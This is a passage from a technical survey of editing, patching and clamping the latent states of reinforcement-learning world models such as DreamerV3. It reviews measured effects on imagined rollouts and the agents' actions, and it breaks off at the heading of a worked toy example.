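Another experiment is harder to explain as disturbance. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The agent solved none of them by default, but could solve most when given a few extra steps to think before moving. Adding vectors for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. In layer 2, the vector for the agent's step was highly successful, while the vector for the box did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box vector worked better than the step vector.

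DRC is in some ways easier to edit than Dreamer. Its memory is laid out like the board, so a researcher who wants to change the plan for one square knows where to add the vector. Dreamer's $h$ has no such layout, and a direction for the same fact could involve any of its coordinates. Researchers also edited DRC's LSTM cell state, which isn't confined to the range from −1 to 1 and so leaves more room for large additions than a GRU's state does.

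### The same shift from different features

Suppose a researcher adds the "has the key" vector to $h_{30}$ after encoding, and the agent becomes more likely to walk toward the locked door. The direction affects the action, but that doesn't mean it stands for the key and nothing else. For small $\alpha$, the change in the log-odds between two actions $a$ and $b$ is

$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} \approx \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla_h \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}$$

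An agent with five actions has only four independent log-odds, so four numbers describe how adding $v$ immediately changes its policy, even if $v$ has 8,192 coordinates. Another vector that changed those log-odds by the same amounts would have the same immediate effect, whether it represented having the key, being late in the episode, or having opened this door before.

A difference of means between agents with and without a key may include a tendency to keep walking forward, because agents that have a key are often already on their way to a door. To test for this, the researcher can add the same vector when the agent is facing a bare wall. If the agent becomes just as likely to walk forward there, the shift at the door is poor evidence that the actor was responding to a key.

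## What remains after a one-time edit

Adding the key vector to $h_{30}$ can change the agent's next action. The edit is made only once, but the model computes $h_{31}$, $h_{32}$ and every later memory from the edited state. Ten steps later, $h_{40}$ might still record a key, might have returned to what it would have been without the edit, or might differ in a way unrelated to keys. The action at step 30 isn't enough to determine which of these happened.

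While the agent is acting, each new frame can counteract the edit, but an imagined rollout receives no new frames. The edit can also have a lasting effect on the environment. If it made the agent step toward the door, the agent is still in a different place after new frames have corrected its latent state. To separate this effect from any lasting change in the latent state, researchers can run the edited model on the frames and actions recorded in the unedited episode. Any remaining difference is then in the latent state alone.

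For a small edit $\delta_0$ to a state of continuous numbers, the difference after $k$ steps is approximately

$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's update at step $i$. If every matrix shrinks every vector by at least some fixed fraction, the difference dies out. But the matrices may stretch some directions and shrink others, so two edits of the same length can last for very different times. Yao and colleagues use this approximation to show that one edit can be better than another for the current prediction and worse for later ones.

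The approximation doesn't cover the sampling of categories, which can erase a small edit to the logits completely.

### Immediate and sustained gain

The most direct evidence for DreamerV3 comes from *RolloutFaith*, Yao and colleagues' framework for measuring how long an edit keeps helping an imagined rollout. They tested DreamerV3, STORM and DIAMOND on 229 events (41 in Crafter, 96 in Cartpole and 92 in CoinRun), running each event with three random seeds in each model. An event is a point in a recorded episode at which to make an edit.

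After four imagined steps, each model received a single edit while predicting the next frame, then continued for eight more steps without further edits. The edited and unedited rollouts used the same actions and coupled noise. Let $q_k$ be the score of the unedited prediction $k$ steps after the edit, and $q'_k$ the score of the edited one. The two gains are

$$\text{immediate} = q'_0 - q_0, \qquad \text{sustained} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\,(q'_k - q_k)$$

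The scores compare the predicted image with the real frame on a scale from 0 to 100. The average excludes real frames that were unsuitable for scoring.

Yao and colleagues had planned to use Breakout, with the ball's position as the score. They dropped the game because their detector found no ball in any of 1,992 frames predicted by DreamerV3. An edit that moved the ball in the latent state would have scored zero, whether or not it lasted.

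The main edit was the donor edit described earlier, which replaces the prior's logits with posterior logits computed from the real frame and leaves $h$ alone. Yao and colleagues call it Reference Activation Patching. These are its gains on DreamerV3 in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Gain | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | +2.71 [1.74, 3.81] | +0.52 [0.29, 0.78] | +1.06 [0.78, 1.38] |
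| Sustained | +1.24 [0.75, 1.78] | +0.92 [0.64, 1.20] | +1.20 [0.76, 1.77] |
| At step 8 | +0.74 [0.01, 1.51] | +0.91 [0.50, 1.34] | +1.18 [0.64, 1.91] |

In Crafter, the average gain over the next eight steps was less than half the immediate gain. In Cartpole and CoinRun, it was slightly larger, but the intervals overlap, so the gain may have stayed the same. The task seems to matter as much as the model. In all three models, the average gain shrank in Crafter and grew in Cartpole as the scoring window increased from one step to eight.

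The actions taken after the edit also matter. When Yao and colleagues split the Crafter events by how much these actions varied, DreamerV3's sustained gain was 0.63 points for the less varied half and 1.99 for the more varied half.

An edited prediction can lose accuracy even while its gain over the unedited one holds steady, because the unedited prediction may be getting worse too. In one STORM rollout in CoinRun, the patch raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0% in the edited rollout and 61.3% in the unedited one. The patch still gave an 8.7-point gain, but the edited prediction was less accurate than the unedited one had been at the start.

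An edit can also improve later predictions while making the current one worse. In one control on DreamerV3 in Crafter, Yao and colleagues computed the replacement logits from images eight steps out of date. The immediate gain, measured at the edited frame, fell from +2.71 to −0.48, but the sustained gain was still positive at +0.42.

The gains on DreamerV3 are small partly because there was little to correct in some tasks. On the CoinRun levels used for development, DreamerV3's unedited predictions already had a terrain accuracy of 94.2%, compared with 90.7% for STORM and 82.1% for DIAMOND. The study used one trained model per task, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

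### Editors without the answer

The reference patch uses the real frame's own logits. The study's ten fitted editors had to estimate a correction from the current logits and features of the current real image, using rules they had learned from other episodes. They fall into several groups:

- The mean correction adds the average change from the training examples. Difference of means subtracts the average logits of examples below the median of a semantic score from the average of those above it.
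- Two editors use a linear probe. One inverts the probe to find the change in logits that should produce the desired features, and the other adds a combination of the probe's directions, scaled to unit length.
- Three editors predict how far to move along each of eight fixed directions. PCA with ridge regression and the "carrier" use a linear map, and the third uses a small neural network. The carrier is adapted from the discs experiment in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, which also made one change and let the model continue alone.
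- LoReFT, a method from research on language models, learns both a few directions and the values the state should take along them. It trains on the image error of the edited frame.
- Concept DAS learns directions along which swapping values between the edited and reference states gives matching outputs. The manifold editor moves the logits along a path through recorded examples.

The table gives their sustained gains on DreamerV3.

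| Editor | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correction | −0.13 [−0.41, 0.14] | +0.10 [−0.14, 0.34] | +0.00 [−0.00, 0.01] |
| Difference of means | −0.04 [−0.18, 0.08] | +0.03 [−0.38, 0.44] | +0.01 [−0.00, 0.03] |
| Inverse probe | +0.19 [−0.02, 0.38] | −0.03 [−0.12, 0.05] | −0.07 [−0.20, 0.07] |
| Normalized probe | +0.32 [−0.12, 0.76] | +0.54 [0.19, 0.88] | +0.18 [0.03, 0.34] |
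| PCA with ridge | −0.15 [−0.48, 0.17] | +1.02 [0.75, 1.29] | +0.37 [0.01, 0.81] |
| Carrier | −0.10 [−0.30, 0.11] | +1.09 [0.81, 1.38] | +0.38 [0.02, 0.84] |
| Small neural network | −0.02 [−0.19, 0.11] | +0.76 [0.51, 1.02] | +0.00 [−0.01, 0.01] |
| LoReFT | −0.12 [−0.41, 0.15] | +3.22 [2.81, 3.63] | +0.30 [0.07, 0.62] |
| Concept DAS | +0.05 [−0.11, 0.22] | +0.44 [0.11, 0.76] | +0.31 [0.00, 0.65] |
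| Manifold | −0.04 [−0.36, 0.31] | +0.60 [0.12, 1.10] | +0.01 [−0.01, 0.03] |

In Crafter, every interval included zero. Seven editors had a clearly positive effect in Cartpole. Five did in CoinRun, though these gains were much smaller than the reference patch's 1.20.

Difference of means had no clear effect in any task, either immediately or later. Its immediate gains were +0.06 in Crafter, −0.35 in Cartpole and +0.00 in CoinRun, and all three intervals include zero. In Cartpole, its sustained gain was 0.03, compared with 0.23 for a random edit of the same size. This is a poor result for latent arithmetic on the logits, but the vector came from two groups of examples that differed in a general score. A vector from matched histories with and without a key might do better. So might a vector added to $h$, which no editor in the study changed.

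The editors had only 15 training events in Crafter, 36 in Cartpole and 23 in CoinRun. Yao and colleagues chose the strength of most edits by their sustained gain on separate validation events, but these gains often did not carry over to the test. Difference of means gained 1.09 points on the Cartpole validation events but only 0.03 in the test. Across the three models, 68 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task did worse in the test than in validation, and 25 changed from helpful to harmful.

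An editor can fail because its correction is too small or because it points in the wrong direction. To tell these apart, Yao and colleagues rescaled the reference patch to match the length of each editor's edits, for most of the editors. On DreamerV3 in Crafter, the patch still gained 0.38 points at LoReFT's length, while LoReFT lost 0.12, so LoReFT's problem there was the direction of its edits rather than their length.

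### The exception in Cartpole

LoReFT beat the reference patch on DreamerV3 in Cartpole by 2.30 points (interval 1.90 to 2.68), and it won with all three random seeds. The size of the edit doesn't explain this advantage, because LoReFT gained 3.22 points, while the reference patch gained 1.18 and a random direction gained 0.24 when scaled to the same length.

The reference patch is not necessarily the best edit. Its logits describe the real frame, but the $h$ it leaves in place has drifted over several imagined steps, and the decoder uses both to produce the image. LoReFT trains on that image, so it can learn logits that compensate for errors in $h$, even if the encoder would never produce those logits.

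One control suggests that LoReFT had learned a general repair. Yao and colleagues gave the editors requests for zero change, using the features of the model's own predicted image as the target. LoReFT still had a sustained gain of 3.22 points, so its benefit didn't depend on information about what was wrong with the prediction. It may have corrected an error that this model makes regularly in Cartpole, though the experiment doesn't identify the error. Such an edit can improve a rollout for many steps without representing any particular fact that a researcher wanted to change.

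### Putting one part of the state back

To find out which part of the state carries the effect, Yao and colleagues edited a rollout as before, then put back one part of the state from the unedited rollout one step later. Call the edited step 0. The computation in DreamerV3 is:

1. The edit changes the code from $z_0$ to $z'_0$ and leaves $h_0$ alone.
2. The recurrent update gives a changed memory, $h'_1 = f(h_0, z'_0, a_0)$.
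3. The prior computes new logits from $h'_1$, and the model samples $z'_1$.
4. The next memory is $h'_2 = f(h'_1, z'_1, a_1)$.

After the third operation, both parts of the state may differ from the unedited rollout. Restoring the unedited code gives $f(h'_1, z_1, a_1)$ as the next memory, and restoring the unedited memory gives $f(h_1, z'_1, a_1)$. The rollout then continues without further edits. This experiment used the first event from each episode or level and ran for 24 steps. The table gives the average gain over steps 9 to 24.

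| Task and edit | Nothing put back | $z_1$ put back | $h_1$ put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, reference patch | +0.60 | +0.47 | +0.17 |
| Cartpole, reference patch | +1.22 | +1.09 | +0.12 |
| CoinRun, reference patch | +0.61 | +0.62 | +0.04 |
| Cartpole, LoReFT | +4.75 | +4.74 | +0.20 |

Restoring the unedited $z_1$ left most of the later gain, while restoring the unedited $h_1$ removed most or nearly all of it. Restoring both reproduced the unedited rollout exactly.

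Part of this result follows from the architecture. With the actions fixed, the edit can affect anything after step 0 only through $h_1$, because the prior has no other input. But at step 1, the effect may be present in both the memory and the new code, and either could have passed it on to $h_2$. The experiment shows that the memory passed on most of it.

The order of the updates suggests why the memory carries most of the edit's effect. The model samples the code $z'_1$ from logits that it computed from the changed memory $h'_1$. Restoring $z_1$ removes that sample but leaves $h'_1$, from which the model computes $h_2$ and then another code. If the researcher restores $h_1$ instead, only $z'_1$ remains from the edit, and it enters the recurrent update once. In Crafter, that code still preserved 0.17 of the 0.60 points, so the memory is not always the only carrier.

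Putting back one part also pairs $h$ and $z$ from different rollouts, and this mismatch could itself damage the predictions. Yao and colleagues tested for this in Cartpole by repeating the procedure after random edits of the same size. Putting back $h_1$ caused a drop of 0.15 points after the random edits and 1.10 after the reference patch. The difference was 0.96, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.49. They have no such control for DreamerV3 in Crafter or CoinRun.

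In STORM, both the sampled code and the transformer's stored history carried much of the reference patch's effect. In DIAMOND, which has no separate memory, almost all of the effect passed through the newest generated frame rather than the three before it.

### Training an editor on later frames

LoReFT's training objective rewards a better picture at the moment of the edit, not a better rollout afterwards. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a second version, Delayed LoReFT, on the average image error over the four frames after the edit:

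$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \ell\big(\hat{x}'_k, x_k\big)$$

Here $\hat{x}'_k$ is the predicted image $k$ steps after the edit, $x_k$ is the real one, and $\ell$ is the mean squared error. The world model's weights stay frozen, and the training signal passes back to the editor through the model's four later state updates.

On DreamerV3 in Cartpole, this lowered the immediate gain from 2.57 to 2.39 and raised the sustained gain from 3.22 to 3.46. The interval for the sustained improvement is 0.08 to 0.41. Over steps 17 to 24 of the longer rollouts, the gain rose from 4.56 to 4.89.

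Delayed LoReFT did less well in the other tasks. In Crafter, it made DreamerV3's later predictions slightly worse, with a sustained effect of −0.17 and an interval entirely below zero. In CoinRun, its sustained gain was 0.14, compared with 0.30 for the original version, although it did better than the original over steps 17 to 24 (0.67 against 0.21).

Delayed LoReFT beat the original on immediate gain in three of the nine combinations of model and task, on sustained gain in five, and over steps 17 to 24 in six. The largest improvement was in DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the sustained gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24. On CoinRun, the delayed version lowered DIAMOND's immediate score by 8.67 points and its sustained score by 1.17. Training on later frames can therefore help an edit last, but with this little data it can also produce an edit that does lasting harm.

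### Better pictures do not imply different actions

All these gains measure the accuracy of predicted images, not the actor's choices, and an edit can change either one without the other.

A similar experiment could measure the effect on the actor by running it on both states at every step and computing

$$A_k = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,\pi(a \mid h_k, z_k)\ \|\ \pi(a \mid h'_k, z'_k)\,\big]$$

The rollouts would still follow the recorded actions, so differences in $A_k$ would come from the latent state, not from the agent taking a different path. If $A_k$ fell to zero while the pictures still differed, the remaining difference would no longer affect the actor's choices at that point, but it could affect them later, for instance when the agent reached a door.

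A lasting effect can also be wrong. In three checkpoints of LeWorldModel, another latent world model, Vakalis compared the imagined effects of interventions with their real effects in a simulated running task. After five steps, the model's predictions were less accurate than assuming the intervention had no effect. A researcher studying a false memory therefore needs to know what the difference is as well as how large it is.

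### When the agent keeps observing

While the agent is acting, new frames can correct an edited code, but by then the edit may have reached the memory. *VIGOR* notes the same problem for disturbed images. The *RolloutFaith* rollouts received no frames after the edit, so their results can't show how quickly this correction works. The closest evidence comes from other recurrent agents.

*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022) describes MILE, a driving agent with a recurrent memory, a prior and a posterior. It learned by imitating an expert in the driving simulator CARLA. In one test, the agent updated its state without ever resetting it and earned a total reward of 7,532. In another, it rebuilt the state from zero before every action, using only the last 12 observations (about 2.4 seconds of driving), and earned almost the same reward, 7,621.

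Adding random noise to MILE's past state reduced its reward to 3,603, so the agent did use its memory. But it apparently needed little information from more than 12 observations ago. If recent frames are enough to rebuild its state, they may also correct many one-time edits. MILE could also drive without images for up to 30% of the time with no loss of performance, and it updated its state whenever images returned. Neither experiment measured how long a single edit lasted, and the noise test disturbed the agent throughout the drive rather than once.

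In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents to solve mazes and play video games. They let each agent repeat the same task until its hidden state followed a regular cycle, then added random noise to the hidden state at one step. In most cases, the state left the cycle briefly and then returned to it.

They also measured how fast nearby states converge. If $\delta_0$ is the initial distance between two runs and $\delta_K$ the distance after $K$ steps, the average rate is essentially

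$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}$$

A negative value means the runs move closer together. At $\lambda = -0.05$, for example, the distance halves about every 14 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the values were consistently negative in trained agents and positive in untrained networks.

Recovery took much longer in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish. Their moving enemies, projectiles and fish keep changing what the agent sees, which probably makes it harder for a regular cycle to form. In the other tasks, the same observations kept repeating, so these tasks may make recovery look easier than it would be for an agent exploring a new maze.

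After a large edit, the latent state might never return to its original cycle. When Li and colleagues started one network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the same repeating sequence of observations, the states settled into many different cycles. Most of these cycles produced actions that didn't match the observations. With live frames, the wrong actions would change what the agent saw next, which would expose the mismatch but not necessarily restore the original memory.

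Random noise is also a poor substitute for a false memory. To remember at step 30 whether it picked up a key at step 5, the agent must keep the states with and without the key different for 25 steps, even when the frames are the same, so its network cannot quickly remove every difference in its hidden state. A useful test compares the key vector with random vectors of the same length, replaying the same frames and actions after each edit. If the key vector's effect lasts much longer, the model's updates preserve that direction better than most, and the rapid recovery from random noise is weak evidence of how long the false memory will last.

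## Holding a latent fixed through an imagined rollout

In an imagined rollout, the model can undo a one-time edit. If a researcher writes a key into the state at the first imagined step, the recurrent update may have erased it four steps later. A clamp prevents this by reapplying the edit at every step. In the diagram of the two loops, a clamp on the code acts at point E and a clamp on the memory acts at point B.

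### Three kinds of clamp

The crudest clamp fixes all of $z$. The researcher chooses a code, for instance one that the encoder produced when the ball was on the right, and substitutes it for the prior's sample at every step. The memory still changes, because $f$ receives a new action and its own previous output each time. But $z$ describes the current scene, which usually changes as the agent moves. After a few steps, the code may describe one place while the memory records that the agent has moved to another.

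A narrower clamp fixes only some of the categorical variables. For example, it can hold variable 5 at option 3 while the prior samples the other 31. The clamp affects those variables one step late, because the model samples all of them independently given $h$ and the clamped value has to pass through $f$ before it can influence them. If several variables encode the same fact, the researcher has to clamp all of them, or the free ones may conflict with the clamped one.

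Overwriting the sampled category is safer than raising its logit. With 16 options per variable, DreamerV3's uniform mixture caps the probability of any option at about 99.06%. Clamping the logits would therefore hold a single variable for 15 consecutive steps only about 87% of the time.

The third kind holds a linear readout of the memory. Suppose a probe reads the key from the memory as $w \cdot h$, and the researcher wants this number to stay at $c$. At every step, the researcher sets

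$$h := h + \frac{c - w \cdot h}{|w|^2}\, w$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $w$ shows that the new readout is exactly $c$, and no shorter change to $h$ would achieve this. If the readout is already $c$, the correction is zero, so the clamp doesn't accumulate the way adding the same vector at every step can. A reasonable choice for $c$ is the average readout over recorded states in which the agent has a key.

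This formula moves the memory along $w$, which can also change information unrelated to the key. Take the earlier example in which the first coordinate of the memory is $k + n$ and the second is $n$, so that the probe for the key $k$ is $w = (1, -1)$. A memory of $(-0.3, -0.3)$ contains no key. Clamping its readout to 1 gives $(0.2, -0.8)$, which has $k = 1$ but also lowers the unrelated quantity $n$ from −0.3 to −0.8. To avoid this, the researcher can read with $w$ but move along another vector $v$, such as the difference of means:

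$$h := h + \frac{c - w \cdot h}{w \cdot v}\, v$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0.7, -0.3)$, and $n$ stays the same. Neither version guarantees that $h$ stays within the GRU's limits, so the researcher has to run the range test at every clamped step.

### One clamped step, in order

1. The recurrent update $f$ computes $h_t$ from the previous memory, code and action.
2. If the clamp is on the memory, the researcher corrects $h_t$ now.
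3. The prior computes its logits from $h_t$, and the model samples $z_t$.
4. If the clamp is on the code, the researcher overwrites the chosen categories now.
5. The actor, reward head, continue head and critic read $h_t$ and $z_t$.
6. The memory, the code and the imagined action enter $f$ for the next step.

If the researcher corrected the memory after the third operation instead of before it, $z_t$ would come from the uncorrected memory. The actor might then receive a memory that includes a key, together with a code sampled as if there were no key.

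| Held at every step | Can respond in the same step | Can respond from the next step |
|---|---|---|
| All of $z$ | Action, reward, value | Memory |
| Some categories of $z$ | Action, reward, value | Memory, other categories |
| A readout of $h$ | Code, action, reward, value | Rest of the memory |

A clamped readout stays at $c$ because the researcher keeps setting it there, so only the free quantities count as results. The discs experiment in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* was a harder test because the model had to continue the changed trajectory by itself after a single edit.

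However, before each correction, the researcher can record $|c - w \cdot h_t| / |w|$, the distance the clamp is about to move the memory. If this distance shrinks toward zero, the model now maintains the change with almost no help from the clamp. If it stays large, the model's dynamics are moving the memory away from the clamped value at every step, and the rollout may be passing through states unlike any in training.

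### True now, or true whatever happens

A one-time edit asks what would follow if something were true now. A clamp asks what would follow if it stayed true whatever happened.

Suppose an agent without a key is in a corridor with a row of locked doors. Each door has a reward of 1 behind it, and opening a door uses up a key. If the researcher adds a key once and the model has learned the rules, the imagined agent opens the first door, loses the key and gets stuck at the second, for a total reward of 1. If the researcher clamps the key instead, the agent still has it after opening the first door, so it can open the second and third doors too and collect a reward at each.

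The clamped rollout describes a corridor where keys don't run out. It is useful for measuring how much the model's predictions depend on keys running out, but it is a poor way to find out what having a key would lead to in the real corridor. For a fact that never changes in the environment, such as the color of a wall, these two questions have the same answer as long as the model retains the fact, and clamping only prevents the model from losing it.

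A useful compromise is to hold the key latent fixed until the door opens and then release it. This keeps the key from disappearing from the rollout on the way to the door, without overriding the model's learned rule for when the key is used up.

The clamp can also interfere with the event the researcher wants to follow. In the agent's real experience, still holding a key just after trying a door may have meant that the door didn't open. If the model learned this association, the permanent key might lead it to predict that the first door is still shut. Decoding the imagined frames would reveal this if the decoder shows doors reliably.

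### What changes inside the rollout

At the first imagined step, a clamp is the same as a one-time edit, so it has the same effect on the actor's probabilities. The two can differ only from the second step on, when the clamp restores the fixed value if the model has changed it.

The researcher has to decide whether to fix the actions or let the actor choose them. If the clamped and unclamped rollouts use the same fixed actions and the same random draws, any difference in predicted reward comes from the world model. But a key doesn't help an agent whose fixed actions never take it to a door. If the actor chooses the actions in both rollouts, the difference in reward also includes the actor's response to the key. It makes sense to run both versions.

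The clamp can change the predicted rewards, the predicted chance that the episode continues and the critic's values, all of which enter Dreamer's estimate of the return. The critic matters more than one might expect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for this estimate with $\lambda = 0.95$. With that setting, DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 and 15 imagined steps, the critic's value for the final state has a weight of

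$$0.997 \times (0.997 \times 0.95)^{14} \approx 0.47$$

in the estimate for the first step, as long as the model predicts that the episode will continue. The critic's values for the states in between add another 0.50.

The critic learned these values in ordinary rollouts, where keys run out. If the clamped agent opens three doors in 15 steps and still has its key at the end, the critic should value that state as having one key, enough for one more door. That value doesn't include the further keys the clamp would supply. The estimated return therefore combines rewards predicted under the clamp with values learned without it, and probably understates the value of a permanent key. Summing the predicted rewards and reporting the critic's values separately avoids this mixture, but the sum then covers only the rollout.

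### The next real action

Clamping a latent throughout an imagined rollout could change every action in that rollout, but it wouldn't change a standard Dreamer agent's next action in the environment, because the actor doesn't use a rollout when it acts.

An agent that plans when it acts, such as PlaNet, is different because a clamp in its rollouts can change the plan it carries out. If the clamp makes a key permanent in those rollouts, the agent might head for a second door that it can't actually open. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's comparison included both kinds of agent. DreamerV3 sampled its actions from its actor, while LeWorldModel planned by searching over imagined rollouts.

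The real actions would also change if the researcher retrained the actor in clamped rollouts. In the paper on the first Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues describe the latent dynamics as a Markov decision process, which is defined by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The clamp changes the transition probabilities, so the actor would be learning in a different environment. It might learn to waste keys on worthless doors because its keys never run out in imagination. Studying this new policy wouldn't explain the old one, which was trained without the clamp.

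To change real actions directly, a researcher can instead apply the clamp in the acting loop, correcting $h$ at each real step. Bush and colleagues did something similar in their Sokoban experiments, adding vectors to the agent's memory at every step.

### Repeated correction in other models

No published experiment appears to have held part of an RSSM's state fixed throughout an imagined rollout. The closest work repeatedly corrects the internal states of other kinds of model.

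In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) tried to make world action models more reliable. These robot controllers are built on video generators that predict future states together with the robot's actions. They can fail when the camera moves, the gripper starts in an unusual position or the image is noisy. Hong and colleagues compared the network's activations on normal and disturbed inputs and found directions that separated the two.

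Adding such a direction at a fixed strength takes no account of how strong the feature already is, so it can overshoot and make the robot's actions worse. Their own method measures the gap between the feature's current strength and a target, which is the same kind of quantity as $c - w \cdot h$. It then chooses corrections that minimize a total cost of the form

$$\sum_k \left( \delta_k^{\top} Q\, \delta_k + u_k^{\top} R\, u_k \right)$$

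where $\delta_k$ is the remaining error, $u_k$ is the correction, and $Q$ and $R$ set how heavily each one counts. A clamp removes the entire error at every step, however large a correction this takes. The feedback method accepts some error in return for smaller corrections.

The method made Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT more robust than they were without steering or with changes to the prompt. In a third model, LingBot-VA, normal and disturbed activations were hard to separate, and steering was correspondingly weak. It therefore seems worth checking how well $w$ separates states with and without a key before clamping along it. The sum runs over the network's layers during one prediction rather than over time steps in an imagined future, so the study has no equivalent of a key that stays in hand after the agent has used it.

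*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) corrects a world model's predictions over time. After each real action, it compares the latent state inferred from the new observation with a running record of the model's predicted state. It multiplies the difference by a gain and uses the result to correct the next predictions, without changing the model's weights. Unlike a clamp, which holds the model to an imagined situation, these corrections bring it closer to the real one.

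The gain would also be useful in a clamp. Multiplying the correction to $h$ by 0.5 leaves half of the error at each step, so the held fact can still change somewhat when the rest of the state conflicts with it.

Yao and colleagues edited DreamerV3's rollouts only once. They recommend that future methods edit the parts of the state that carry an effect forward, so that the effect lasts without repeated correction. In their rollouts, the memory was the main part that did this. Clamping the code while the memory still contains the old fact may therefore be less effective than clamping a readout of the memory.

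### How accurate are unclamped rollouts?

If the model's ordinary rollouts are wrong, a clamped rollout is weak evidence about what would happen in the environment, though it still shows what the model predicts. Three studies from 2026 tested how accurate such rollouts are.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured whether the model's imagined states match the states it infers when it sees what really happened. They call this latent rollout consistency, or LRC. If $s_{e,H}$ is the state inferred from the real observations at step $H$ of episode $e$, $\hat{s}_{e,H}$ the imagined state and $\bar{s}_H$ the average inferred state over all episodes, then

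$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e |s_{e,H} - \hat{s}_{e,H}|^2}{\sum_e |s_{e,H} - \bar{s}_H|^2}$$

A perfect model scores 100%, and one that always predicts the average state scores 0%. The researchers trained DreamerV3 and two other agents on three simple control tasks, four times for each combination of task and input type. The test used 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. For each episode, they ran DreamerV3 500 times from the same starting state with the recorded actions and averaged the imagined states.

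On CartPole, DreamerV3 trained on the simulator's state variables scored 95.2% after 10 steps and 81.9% after 30. Trained on images, it scored 63.8% after 10 steps. Across the tasks, rollouts of image-trained models got worse faster than those of state-trained ones, and approached the accuracy of assuming nothing moves.

Agents could earn high rewards without accurate rollouts. One version of TD-MPC2, another of the agents, earned a reward of 865 on CartPole with an LRC of 5.0% after 30 steps. A TD-MPC2 agent trained on state variables earned 878 with an LRC of 83.4%. DreamerV3 could also solve tasks with a very low LRC.

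Giving the image-trained models the true velocities improved the rollouts of the other two agents but not DreamerV3's. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest this may be because the velocities reach DreamerV3's posterior but not its prior. If so, information that the agent has while observing can be missing from its rollouts, which use only the prior.

The test was demanding because the actions were random and each rollout started at the beginning of an episode, when an image-based model has had little chance to observe motion. A rollout that starts mid-episode and follows the agent's own policy may be more accurate.

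In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) did let the agent's policy choose the actions. They trained agents with Gaussian and categorical RSSMs on four simulated control tasks, five times each. The categorical version lacked most of DreamerV3's other changes, so the results may not carry over exactly to DreamerV3. They trained a decoder to read the robot's body position from the latent state. They could then run the policy in imagination for 50 steps, carry out the same actions in the simulator, and compare the two.

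The position error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement among several networks trained to predict the next latent state, which should be high where the model is unreliable, is a common warning sign, but it did not track this error. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, even as the position error increased.

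Berger and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model's transitions pull a rollout toward states that were common in training. They base this on two-dimensional plots of the best run for each task, and call it an observation rather than a definitive finding. They measured rewards more extensively, using 1,000 random starting states for each trained agent. Predicted rewards were accurate when observations kept updating the state, but systematically too high in pure imagination. The states common in training probably tend to be ones in which the trained agent is doing well.

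This bias could imitate the effect of a clamp. If holding the key fixed pushes the state somewhere unfamiliar, the model may drift back toward familiar, high-reward states, raising the predicted reward for reasons unrelated to keys. Clamping random directions with corrections of the same size is a useful control. A researcher who controls the simulator can run a stronger test by changing the rule so that doors no longer use up keys, then carrying out the imagined actions in the changed simulator.

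In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether a finished world model is good enough to train a new policy. They trained five agents on Pong, froze each agent's world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it with the agent's original learning method. They then tested the new policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. Each result comes from one training run and 20 test games.

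| World model | Original agent | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

DreamerV3 was the only one of the five whose original agent was already weak. But its drop extended beyond Pong. Across 26 Atari games, the new policy did worse than the original agent in 23, tied in two and did better in one.

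Lu and colleagues also let a separate policy, trained in the real game, play inside the frozen models. In DreamerV3's rollouts, the ball sometimes disappeared. A clamp on the ball's position can't work if the model has stopped representing the ball. The ball seems to disappear partly because a small object has little influence on the reconstruction loss. When they added a loss on the ball's pixels, the scores of policies trained on DreamerV3's imagined frames improved from −19.2 to −13.4, which is still poor.

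A poor model can produce a better agent, possibly because the model only has to be accurate near what the current policy does, since new data keep correcting it as the policy changes. To test this, Lu and colleagues froze the world model at the end of normal training and continued training the actor for half as long again. DreamerV3's agent finished with a score of −21.0, compared with 1.0 when the model kept learning. But STORM and Simulus did not get appreciably worse in the same test, so this can't be the whole explanation.

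These results make it harder to learn anything from retraining an actor in clamped rollouts. The retrained actor would differ from the original even without a clamp, so it should be compared with an actor retrained in unclamped rollouts of the same frozen model. In Pong, that second actor would already lose almost every point, so a clamp that makes the policy worse would be undetectable.

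## One change made in several ways: a worked example

These edits are easier to compare on an invented agent small enough to calculate by hand. The agent comes to a series of junctions, each with a sign whose arrow points left or right, and turns left or right at each one. Its choice doesn't affect which sign comes next.

The agent's task resembles the T-maze, a standard memory test. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes the T-maze as a corridor where only the first cell shows the agent which way to turn, and the agent has to remember this until the junction. The toy version has a sign at every junction, so the current image can contradict the agent's memory.

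### The toy agent's equations

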